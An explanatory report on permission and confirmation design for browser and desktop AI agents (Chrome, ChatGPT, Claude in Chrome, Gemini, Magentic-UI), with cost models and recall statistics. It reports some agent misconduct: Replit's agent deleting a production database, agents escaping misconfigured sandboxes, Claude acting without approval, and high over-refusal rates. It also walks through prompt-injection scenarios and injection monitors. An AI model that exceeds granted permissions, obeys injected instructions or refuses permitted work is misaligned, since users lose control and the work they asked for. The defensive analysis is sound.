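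When Chrome's agent needs a new origin, a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. Google keeps untrusted web content away from this function so that text injected into a page can't directly influence the decision. Chrome also has a model that reviews individual actions.

One of the invoices might contain a hidden instruction to upload the user's mailbox to an attacker's website. The agent may follow it, but the upload fails if the gate has kept the attacker's origin out of both sets. An instruction to email the same messages to the attacker is harder to stop, because the task requires write access to the mail service, which can deliver to any address. Even with the origin limit, the system therefore needs to check the recipient before the agent sends an email.

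### The proposal for WebDriver BiDi

Chrome's origin sets apply to Google's own agent. Other developers' agents often control browsers through automation protocols such as WebDriver BiDi, which developers originally used to test websites. W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026) defines the protocol as a mechanism for remotely controlling browsers and similar software. Infobae reports that such protocols can give agents broad powers, which leaves each developer to set limits for its own agent.

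In November 2026, Google engineers said they intended to prototype an extension that would move some of those limits into the browser. An agent would start with restricted permissions and request access to particular pages or functions, and the user or the browser would decide what to grant. Permission to visit a page would be separate from permission to interact with it, so an agent could be allowed to read a page but not to click its buttons or fill in its forms. The user could also withdraw permissions during a session.

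In one proposed use, an agent can browse a shop freely, but the browser stops it from moving to an outside payment domain. TecnoAndroid explains that the browser would enforce such limits even if the agent's reasoning had led it to treat the action as allowed.

In the invoice task, an agent with permission only to visit the site could read the billing page but couldn't press "Pay now" or "Download". Once the user lets it click, the browser can't distinguish between the two buttons. Infobae notes the same weakness with a button that moves to the next page and one that deletes information. The block on outside domains would stop the payment if "Pay now" led to a separate payment provider, but not if the vendor charged a saved card on the same site.

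The proposal also leaves open what the permission screen would look like and how precise each permission would be. The proposal is at an early stage. *PSA* (2023), a discussion among Chromium developers, explains that an intent to prototype comes before code for a new feature, and that releasing the feature requires a separate intent to ship. Google hasn't said whether or when these permissions will reach Chrome.

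### Hiding passwords from the model

An agent can log in without receiving the password if a password manager fills it in after the user or a rule approves the agent's login request. If the model never receives the password, injected text can't make the model leak it. Google said in December 2025 that Chrome's agent has no direct access to stored passwords and asks the user before signing in with Google's password manager.

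Meta similarly says that its personal agent, Muse, can use stored passwords and payment methods without seeing them, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon disputes part of this, saying that Muse appears to capture and store its customers' credentials. The two statements may be compatible, since a company can store a password securely while keeping it from the model.

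Hiding the password from the agent protects the password but does little to limit what the agent can do after login. The agent then has a live session and can usually do whatever the site lets the user do. An account with fewer permissions would be safer, such as one that can download invoices but can't approve payments, but many sites don't offer such accounts to ordinary customers.

### Apps and files on the desktop

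On a desktop, permissions for each app take the place of a site list. Claude asks before it uses an app for the first time, but actions in one app can affect another. Anthropic gives the example of an email link that opens in Chrome even though the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. The software can keep the Chrome window out of Claude's view, but it can't stop the link from opening. A link that confirms a subscription or an order might take effect as soon as it opens.

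Google added similar control to its Gemini app for the Mac on 19 November 2026. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* explains that Gemini works in an isolated background window while the user does something else. The user chooses which apps it may access, can watch or pause it, and approves key actions. The window keeps the agent out of the user's way but doesn't isolate it the way a virtual machine does, because Gemini still works with the user's local files and desktop apps.

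Gemini also makes temporary copies of the files it touches. According to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*, the app deletes these copies when the user starts a new task or after 24 hours. The copies make a damaged file easier to recover if the user notices in time, but they don't help with a sent message or a wrong total discovered the following week.

*AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that Google's documentation also warns that Gemini can read login codes that appear in a messaging app, and that malicious instructions in one app could cause it to act in another. Access to both the browser and the messages app therefore gives an agent more power than either permission suggests on its own. For example, an agent trying to log in may be able to see the code sent to confirm that a person is present.

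Apple is tightening the macOS permissions these products depend on. Cross reports that the second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, split the "Device Control and Data Access" permission into "System & App Protection Override" and "Accessibility". According to Cross, users can now limit an agent to particular apps or folders instead of approving one broad permission. Apple may still change this before the final release.

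Apple has also said that some developers use Full Disk Access when users don't fully understand what they have granted. This permission opens up a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access* quotes Apple promising controls that will require "very explicit user action" before an app gets this access. The article also describes an unreleased Gemini setting that would let it read, change or delete files anywhere on the Mac, and use the network without asking each time. Gemini would still ask before buying something or accepting legal terms. Users who turned on the setting would lose most of the protection of Gemini's own limits, so Apple's controls could be the last enforced check on access to files.

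### When a boundary can replace prompts

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. This is the best-known measurement of how many prompts a boundary can prevent. The sandbox lets the agent work freely in its project folder and contact approved servers, and the user gets a prompt when the agent tries to go further. Anthropic argues that the sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because an agent with an open network could send secret keys to an attacker, and an agent with open file access could change the system to escape its network limits.

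The figure measures prompts, not harm. Suppose a task would normally produce 50 prompts, each costing the user 50 cents. An 84% cut leaves eight and saves $21, but the user now relies on the boundary to contain the other 42 actions. If a harmful action that got through a gap would cost $10,000, and the user would have caught it 80% of the time, removing the prompts saves money only if such an action gets through in fewer than about one task in 380. If approval fatigue has lowered the catch rate to 20%, the threshold is about one in 95. A boundary is easier to justify when the prompts it replaces weren't working well, but it still has to hold in almost every task.

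Boundaries fail, often because someone has misconfigured them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let the agent write to live resources during development work. In 2026, agents under test also reached outside systems from environments that their developers had misconfigured. A designer who removes permission prompts therefore needs to test the boundary by trying to cross it, and to repeat the test when the configuration changes.

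The 84% figure probably doesn't apply to browser agents. A coding agent spends much of its time editing files and running commands in one folder, where a sandbox can contain most mistakes, while a browser agent works on other people's servers. A browser agent can download and total invoices inside a sandbox, but the email has to leave the sandbox. For browser and desktop agents, a sandbox should eliminate the most permission prompts during steps that only read or prepare things.

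### The site owner's consent

A user can let an agent into an account even if the site's owner doesn't want it there. The leading case is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, after finding "strong evidence" that it broke a computer-fraud law, and that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban on 4 August.

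The appeals court reasoned that Perplexity's users were the ones accessing Amazon, with the agent as their tool. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the reasoning depended on how Comet works. The user's browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that browser and return navigation instructions, but never contact Amazon directly.

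When an agent runs on a company's remote machine, the company's computer does contact the site. The court didn't rule on that arrangement, and the result might be different. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, suggests that the ruling gives developers a strong incentive to build agents that operate through users' own browsers and devices. If so, the law may push developers from remote machines towards settings where a mistake can affect more of the user's accounts and files.

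The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to access websites. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on the same article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. A user who clicks "Allow" may therefore be breaking an agreement with the site, and an ordinary approval prompt doesn't mention this.

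*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Meta's Muse from its store, telling users that an unauthorised agent violated its Conditions of Use. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a federal judge had narrowed the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

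Designers can require an agent to have the site's permission as well as the user's. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file, agent-permissions.json, in which site owners would state what agents may do on their sites. It extends the idea of robots.txt, the file that lists pages web crawlers should avoid. Owners could then block only the agents that ignore their rules. The file can't force an agent to comply, so the browser or the agent's software would have to check it before the agent acts. If a site refuses access, the agent should stop and tell the user, who may be able to finish the task by hand.

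## Which actions require the user's approval

An agent that is allowed to work on a site can press any button there, and most of those buttons do no harm. The rule q × p × L > c would determine which clicks need a prompt, but nobody knows p or L for a click on a page the agent has never seen. Designers therefore classify actions by properties that usually go with a large loss. The class determines whether the agent goes ahead, asks first, hands over to the user or refuses.

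### What makes an action consequential

According to its *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI drew up these classes for its first browser agent by rating tasks and actions on how badly they could harm the user or others and how easy the result would be to reverse. In practice, six properties tend to put an action in a stricter class.

Some actions are harder to reverse than others. A user can remove an item from a shopping cart without help, but needs the shop's cooperation to return a parcel. OpenAI counted an error as easily reversed if fixing it took a few minutes.

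With *money*, the loss from a single payment is easy to see, but a free trial that turns into a subscription can cost far more than the amount on the screen.

*Messages sent in the user's name* reach people who may act on them before the user notices a mistake.

Losing control of *sensitive data* harms the user even if nothing in their accounts changes. Typing the data into a form may be enough to expose it, because a web page can transmit the contents before anyone presses "Submit".

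*Changes to access rights* include sharing a folder through a public link and letting a new app read a mailbox. The user can withdraw the access later, but can't retrieve what someone copied in the meantime.

*Effects on other people* need to be considered separately because those people never see the prompt. If an agent wrongly cancels a meeting, everyone invited loses time. Users who consider only their own interests will ask for too few prompts, because they have to answer each one while much of the harm from an error falls on others.

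OpenAI's own test shows how well these properties identify real errors. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were more serious: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. With so few cases, the true rate of serious errors could be from about 2% to 11%.

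The email and the food order clearly belong in a stricter class. Removing labels is a less obvious case. A user can easily put one label back, but after a bulk removal may not know which messages had it, so a designer has to consider how many items an action affects. The medication reminder has none of the six properties, since it is free, private and quick to change, but a user who trusts it could miss a dose if it is wrong. A policy based on a list of action types would probably not require approval for it.

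### A shoe order, click by click

OpenAI's example of a task with a risky step is buying a pair of shoes. Suppose the user wants black running shoes in size 9 for under $100. A designer might treat the clicks like this:

| Click | What it changes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Search and filter | Nothing outside the page | Go ahead |
| Choose a size | Nothing outside the page | Go ahead |
| "Add to cart" | A list the user can edit | Go ahead |
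| "Check out" | The shop shows a form | Go ahead |
| Enter the delivery address | The shop receives personal data | Ask, unless the shop already has it |
| Enter the card number | The shop receives payment data | The user takes over |
| Tick "Save this card" | The shop can charge the card again later | Ask, or leave it unticked |
| "Place order" | The shop charges the card and ships the shoes | Ask, showing item, size, total and address |

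An error costs much more after the agent clicks "Place order" than after it clicks "Add to cart", though the two actions may look identical. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong size. Correcting the cart takes 20 cents' worth of the user's time, while returning the shoes costs $25 in postage and effort. If the user catches 80% of errors when prompted, a prompt before "Add to cart" saves an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × $0.20, or less than one cent, while a prompt before "Place order" saves an average of $1. If each prompt costs the user 50 cents, only the prompt before the order is worthwhile.

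Asking for approval on the final order page also covers most of the earlier clicks, because the user can still see and correct a wrong size or colour there. But it comes too late to protect the user's address. If the agent has already typed the address into a fraudulent shop's site, cancelling the order won't get it back, so data entry needs its own check.

### Operator's rules in January 2025

OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before finalising an action that affected the outside world, such as placing an order, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Operator asked the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors). OpenAI said Operator didn't collect or screenshot what the user typed during a takeover. In the shoe task, the user would have entered the card number and then approved the order.

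On sensitive sites such as email and financial services, Operator ran in *watch mode*, which paused the run if the user became inactive or left the page. This safeguard is expensive. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, ten minutes of watching costs $5, as much as ten 50-cent prompts. Watch mode also couldn't detect whether a user who was present was paying attention.

Operator was also meant to refuse some high-risk tasks outright, including banking transactions, stock trades and decisions about job applications. In a test on artificially generated examples, it refused 94% of these tasks.

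These rules didn't guarantee that Operator would ask when it was stuck or confused. Futurism quoted an early user who was annoyed that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

### Testing whether the model asks

OpenAI measured how often Operator asked for confirmation when it was supposed to, a metric called *recall*. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator's average recall was 92%. If every task counted equally, it failed to ask in about 49 of them.

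OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%. With a recall of 92%, users would have to stop about 98% of the errors they were asked about to achieve that reduction (0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90). Participants in Zhou and colleagues' first study stopped a smaller share.

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its o3 model and repeated the test. Recall rose to 94%, and the model asked before every financial transaction. With 607 tasks, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the overall improvement may be chance. The perfect financial score is probably based on far fewer tasks. If the 20 categories were of equal size, each would have about 30 tasks. A model that misses one confirmation in ten would get a perfect score on 30 tasks about 4% of the time.

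OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported critical actions separately. The next two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (both 2026).

| Model | Date | Overall or general recall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% (later restated as 90.8%) | Not reported | Not reported |
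| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% (later restated as 92.1%) | 100% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in March 2026, so the last two rows aren't comparable with the others. It also warned that the 91.0% for ChatGPT agent was too low, because many of the recorded failures were grading errors. Even so, the results show fairly clearly that the models almost always asked before payments and that most of the missed confirmations involved less dramatic actions. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for the 2026 test, so the fall from 100% to 98% for high-stakes messages could be a real decline or noise.

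OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models. The tests measure whether the model asked, but not whether its question included what the user needed to answer it.

### The current rules in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that Operator's successor is no longer available. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the last day for Atlas, its web browser. ChatGPT now does browser tasks mainly in a *cloud browser* on a remote machine and a *built-in browser* in its desktop app.

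The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT should ask before taking an action that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Its examples are making a payment and confirming a booking. Permission to visit a site doesn't cover purchases there, so ChatGPT should still ask before buying anything.

OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* gives a more explicit list for browser tasks. ChatGPT asks before it shares personal information, makes a purchase, deletes data, changes account permissions or sends a message for the user. For sensitive information, it explains what it will share, with whom and why. It then asks immediately before sending the information, even if the user has already approved the site or the whole task. Text on a website can't count as the user's approval.

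Takeover has changed since Operator. The user now enters a password in a secure form that passes it to the remote browser without showing it to the model, and a separate model first checks the login request for signs of phishing. The user can still take over if the agent gets stuck, although MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reported in August 2026 that the interface was sometimes frozen after the agent had asked for help.

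The current rules for the cloud browser don't mention watch mode. The agent can keep working after the user closes their computer, and it pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. This saves the user far more time than Operator could on sensitive sites, but because nobody is watching, it is more serious when the agent fails to ask for confirmation.

The limits have also changed quickly. In July 2026, the launch version of OpenAI's cloud browser page ruled out all logins and payments, and a task that needed either one stopped. OpenAI added logins in August, and the current page lists payments among the actions that need confirmation.

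OpenAI can now make such changes more quickly because, starting with GPT-5.4, it trained the model to follow a written policy supplied with its instructions. Operator had learned a single confirmation policy in training. Developers who build their own agents on the model can adjust part of the written policy, but OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions still apply. A written policy is easier to correct than trained behavior, but the model's adherence to it still depends on training.

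### Claude in Chrome and Gemini's auto browse

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude act in the user's own browser. The 30 August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three actions that need explicit permission in every permission mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations, and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. It also prohibits some actions in every mode, including several that ChatGPT may take after asking.

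| Action | ChatGPT | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Asks | Prohibited |
| Sending a message | Asks | On neither list |
| Entering sensitive data | Asks just before sending | Asks; card and ID data prohibited |
| Deleting | Asks | Permanent deletion prohibited |
| Changing access rights | Asks | Asks |
| Downloading a file | May ask before saving | Asks, even on a site the user always allows; untrusted sources prohibited |

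The table shows the written rules, which the agents might not always follow. The ChatGPT entry on downloads comes from OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Claude is also not allowed to create accounts, trade investments, give financial advice, change system files or carry out instructions from emails and web pages.

Claude is banned from making purchases, but this makes little difference to the shoe order. Claude can fill the cart, and the user then has to press "Place order". With ChatGPT, the user has to read a prompt and approve it. Both take a few seconds, though only ChatGPT lets the user approve the order from a phone without opening the shop's page. The advantage of the ban is that, if Claude obeys it, the user keeps control of the purchase even when the agent fails to ask for approval.

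Claude's lists don't fully cover sending messages. In the invoice task, ChatGPT should ask before it emails the summary to accounts. Claude will ask if the user has chosen to approve each action manually. In the automatic mode, a safety check reviews the email and may allow it without asking the user. Anthropic tells users to supervise closely when Claude sends messages for them, but users have to remember to do this themselves.

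The guide also seems inconsistent. Anthropic says that in "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. Yet the three actions on the permission list are supposed to need explicit approval in every mode. A careful user would assume that the prompt might not appear. Anthropic separately advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts at all.

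Google's rule for auto browse, Chrome's Gemini agent, is vaguer. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that auto browse is designed to pause for confirmation before "certain sensitive tasks". It asks before signing in with a saved password, for example. Google says it can place a week's grocery order, so it evidently doesn't rule out purchases the way Claude does. The newspaper's reviewer recommends that users be stricter, letting the agent fill the cart but pressing pay themselves.

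### Where the categories break down

A rule that requires approval based on a button's name fails because buttons with the same name can do different things. In one shop, "Continue" leads from the address form to the payment form, and in another it places the order. "Submit" may start a search or file a visa application. Even "Add to cart" isn't always harmless, since a ticket site may hold the seats for ten minutes so that no one else can buy them.

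The page can also change between the user's approval and the click. In an example from OpenAI's guide for developers, the agent may click only on a control called "Show pickup details". The program first checks that the proposed click falls inside that control. It checks again just before clicking and stops if the control has moved. Without the second check, the agent might click on something that had appeared at that point on the screen after the user gave approval.

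A simpler approach is to let the agent read freely and ask before it changes anything. OpenAI offers this setting for the apps that a user connects to ChatGPT. It works well when the app clearly separates reading from writing. Websites often don't, and opening a link can confirm a subscription. The agent also asks too often, because the setting treats renaming a draft the same as deleting a folder. Another setting lets the agent make low-risk changes without asking, but then someone has to decide which changes are low-risk.

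Broad categories produce needless approval prompts. Claude must ask before it downloads a file even on a site that the user always allows, so an invoice task with three vendors could produce three prompts for downloads the user already requested. The ban on following instructions from web content is meant to stop prompt injection, but taken literally it would also cover a vendor's note to click a link for the invoice, or a user's reasonable request to do what a colleague asks in an email.

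A prompt that repeats the user's request can still be useful. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user tells Operator to delete all the emails under a label for GitHub notifications, and Operator selects them and asks whether to proceed. The user has already approved the deletion but hasn't seen which emails Operator selected. A prompt that shows the label and the number of messages lets the user catch a wrong selection, while a bare "Are you sure?" adds almost nothing. Wrong selections are a real risk, since two of the five serious errors in OpenAI's test involved bulk changes to email labels.

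A general rule about consequences avoids some of the problems with listing the actions that need approval, but it requires the agent to predict what each click will do. Rules that apply to single actions also can't be used to detect harm caused by a combination of permitted actions.

### What missed and needless prompts cost

If an agent doesn't ask for confirmation when it should, the user loses a chance to stop an error. A false alarm, meaning an unnecessary request for confirmation, takes up the user's time and attention. OpenAI's confirmation scores measure only missed confirmations, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

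Suppose a task has N actions, of which K need confirmation. The model has recall R and asks before a share f of the other actions. Compared with perfect prompting, the expected extra cost is

K × (1 − R) × (q × p × L − c) + (N − K) × f × c

The first part is the net benefit lost through missed prompts, and the second is the time wasted on needless ones. Suppose a task has 318 actions, as on OSWorld 2.0, and three of them need confirmation. Recall is 92% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. As before, a prompt costs 50 cents, the chance of error is 2%, and the user catches 80% of errors.

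If an error would cost $100, missed prompts cost about 26 cents per task, while needless prompts cost $3.15. About seven in ten of the prompts the user sees are needless, which is likely to cause approval fatigue and reduce q. If an error would cost $10,000, missed prompts cost about $38 per task and matter far more than the time wasted on needless prompts.

OpenAI did publish a false-alarm rate for another part of Operator, a monitor that paused the run when it suspected prompt injection. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about 0.34%. At that rate, a task with 318 screens would have about one needless pause. OpenAI put the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, at 90%, but precision depends on how common attacks are. If only one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34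 false alarms for every correct one.

Refusals involve the same trade-off, and OpenAI measured both sides. On a standard test of ChatGPT conversations, Operator refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. On a test of agent tasks, the o3 version of Operator reduced unnecessary refusals from 30% to 13%. ChatGPT agent later refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, down from 98% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI has also tracked unnecessary requests for confirmation, but in ordinary ChatGPT conversations rather than in computer use.

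The acceptable false-alarm rate for an action should depend on how much an error would cost. Suppose the designer makes the model more cautious, which raises recall from 92% to 99% and false alarms from 2% to 5%. For each task in the example above, this wastes another $4.73 of the user's time. It recovers 23 cents of lost benefit when an error costs $100, and about $33 when an error costs $10,000. The designer should therefore accept many false alarms before a bank transfer or a change to sharing settings, and very few before a download or an edit to a draft.

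## Approving a single action, a whole plan or a standing rule

The number of prompts also depends on how much each approval covers. In the invoice task, the user could approve every click, the three vendors' sites, a plan for the whole job, or a standing rule that the agent may download invoices. A broader approval saves more time, but the user gives it knowing less about what the agent will do.

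| What the approval covers | What the user sees | What the agent may then do | How the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The proposed click, message or download | That action only | The agent takes the action |
| One site | The site's name | Act on that site repeatedly | The conversation ends, or the user revokes it |
| One plan | A list of sites and an approach | Anything that fits the plan | The task ends, or the agent needs to leave the plan |
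| One session | The site or app the agent wants to use | Use it for the rest of the session | The session ends |
| All future cases | A rule, or an "always allow" button | Every matching action, including in later tasks | The user changes or revokes it |

The rows overlap because an approval has both a scope and a duration. Permission to use a vendor's site might last for one conversation or for years.

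The cost comparison for a single prompt extends to broader approvals. Let E be the loss expected from a task that nobody checks. Suppose that approving n actions separately costs c per prompt and prevents a share q₁ of that loss, while approving a plan costs C in total and prevents a share q₂. The plan is the better choice when

(q₁ − q₂) × E < n × c − C

For example, a task might need either 20 prompts, each taking 50 cents' worth of the user's time, or one plan that takes $1 worth to read. If single prompts would prevent 80% of the expected loss E and the plan only 30%, the plan is better if E is below $18. Approval fatigue lowers q₁, the share of the loss that single prompts prevent, which makes the plan more attractive.

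A user reviewing a plan can see that the agent has misunderstood "last month", but not that it will later send the summary to the wrong person. A designer can therefore combine plan approval with a separate prompt before the agent sends the email.

### Plans and permission modes in Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome has three permission modes. In "Manually approve", the user reviews what Claude proposes. In "Automatically approve", a safety check runs on each action, and Claude involves the user only when needed. In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions, so Anthropic recommends it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task.

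Manual mode works differently in the extension's two side panels. In the older "classic" panel, Claude first proposes a plan that names the sites it would use and describes its approach. For the invoice task, the plan might list the three vendors' sites and the mail service, and propose to download October's invoices, add them up and email the total. The user can click "Approve plan", or click "Make changes" and tell Claude what to do differently.

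Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it without asking about each step, though it still asks before sensitive actions such as downloads. If the second vendor's billing link leads to a separate invoicing service that isn't in the plan, Claude has to request access. It also has to ask before departing from the planned approach. The list of sites is easier to enforce than the approach, because deciding whether a click fits "download October's invoices" takes judgement.

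The newer panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, has no plan. Claude may ask a question or two at the start, and in manual mode it then requests approval before each action. The user can choose "Allow this time only", "Allow all for this website" or "Deny". A user who is tired of prompts on the mail site can stop them only by allowing everything there that Claude doesn't treat as sensitive or prohibited, which probably includes sending messages.

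By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had given the Cowork panel to Max and Team subscribers and was extending it to Pro. Its default is "Automatically approve", so fewer users now see a plan or approve individual actions. If the safety check keeps blocking Claude, it goes back to asking about each step.

A user can revoke a site's "always allow" status in the extension's settings, which also show a history of permissions. The permission mode is easier to overlook because the Cowork panel keeps the user's choice for later sessions. Someone who picks "Skip all approvals" for a harmless search could still be using it a week later when they start the invoice task.

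### Planning together in Magentic-UI

Plan approval is more useful if the user can edit the plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft prototype built around this idea. A lead agent called the Orchestrator assigns steps of the plan to other agents that browse, write code and handle files, and it can also assign steps to the user.

If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the agent responsible. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message, or accept the plan. This lets the user add knowledge the agent lacks. In one example, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows the official one is sold only on Microsoft's site.

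Work starts only after the user accepts the plan. At each round, the Orchestrator checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. The user can also pause the agent and take over its browser, which runs in an isolated container without the user's cookies or history. An optional allowlist restricts the browser to certain sites, and the agent needs explicit approval to go elsewhere.

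Accepting a plan doesn't approve every action in it. An *action guard* checks each action before the agent takes it, using one of three labels that the developer has assigned:

- *Always irreversible*, such as uploading a file: the guard asks the user.
- *Never irreversible*, such as scrolling: the action goes ahead.
- *Maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button: a language model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

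Most of the difficult cases are in the last group, because a click can either open a menu or place an order. With the fixed labels, the model doesn't have to judge actions whose risk is obvious.

Users can also save a plan from a finished task and run it again, for example to book the same shuttle every day. The action guard still applies, so saving a plan does not give the agent standing permission for every action in it.

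Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks can require browsing, reading files and running code. Language models simulated the user by commenting on the plan, helping when the agent asked, and supplying an answer if the agent failed to produce one.

| Setting | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | None |
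| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with extra information about the task | 51.9% | 10% |

These gains required few interruptions. With the better-informed user, the agent asked for help about once every nine tasks, averaging 1.1 requests in the tasks where it asked at all. These figures don't include the time the user spent on the plan.

It's hard to tell how much of the gain came from planning. The better-informed user had a human-written solution plan for each task, which a real user wouldn't have, and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. If all those answers were correct, they could account for most of the 21.6-point improvement. Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in without being asked. But they also get bored and make mistakes. The experiment measured correct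 answers, so it doesn't show whether plan approval prevents harmful actions. It also used old models. The agents ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the stronger simulated user ran on o4-mini from April 2025.

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Six thought the approval prompt for adding an item to the cart was unnecessary. Three were annoyed at having to approve plan changes they had asked for. Four wanted another option besides approving or rejecting an action. For example, a user who sees the wrong size in the cart usually wants the agent to correct it, but can't request that when the prompt offers only "Allow" and "Deny".

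### How long an approval lasts

ChatGPT's Chrome extension asks permission before using each new website, which it identifies by host, such as example.com. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, which documents it under an earlier name, says users can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI expanded what the extension can do in a user's tabs. According to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), users can now allow a site once, always allow it, or allow all sites.

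Unlike Claude's plan, a site approval in ChatGPT doesn't describe the work the agent will do, so the user relies more on ChatGPT's separate confirmations for purchases and messages.

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* distinguishes approvals that last for one *turn* from those that last for one *thread*. A turn is the agent's work in response to a single message, and a thread is the whole conversation. If the user approves a vendor's site for one turn and the agent then stops to ask which month they meant, the user's reply may start a new turn, and the agent would have to ask for approval again. Approving the site for the whole thread avoids this, but a thread can last for weeks and move on to unrelated work, and the approval would still apply.

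Members of a business workspace may also be able to save approvals that cover all websites, with separate permissions for access, uploads, downloads, browsing history and a powerful debugging interface. Such limits can loosen, as the one on browsing history did. In its earlier documentation, OpenAI limited history access to a single request and offered no "always allow" option, but the newer page lists history among the permissions that members can save if their administrator agrees. OKDiario's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026) reports that the store listing still describes the extension as asking every time.

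An administrator can block sites, and a user's approval doesn't override the block. But Digital Matters reports that these site rules don't apply when ChatGPT operates the browser through Computer Use, its tool for controlling desktop apps. An administrator who wants to keep ChatGPT off the payroll site therefore also needs to stop Computer Use from operating the browser.

Permissions are often harder to withdraw than to give. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others learned rules from the user's decisions but provided no way to reverse them. If a user allowed one urgent payment, such a system might allow later payments too.

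They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. These products generally gave users more ways to change permissions, but Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke a Cowork session's access to a folder. A new session started without that access, but an old one still had it when the user reopened it.

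The settings didn't always match what happened, either. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Claude once created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but no setting guaranteed a prompt, so the user could only rule out unapproved actions by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, while its chat mode asked before every action that needed permission and couldn't accept approval in advance. OpenAI has since withdrawn agent mode, and the other products may have changed too. The researchers could observe only how the products behaved, because the code is closed.

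### Rules that users write in advance

Michael and Roesner found that the academic proposals had three main aims: to take little of the user's time, to state rules with formal precision, and to enforce them without depending on an AI model's judgement. None of the 21 proposals fully achieved all three. Rules in ordinary language are quick to write, for instance, but software has to translate them before it can enforce them.

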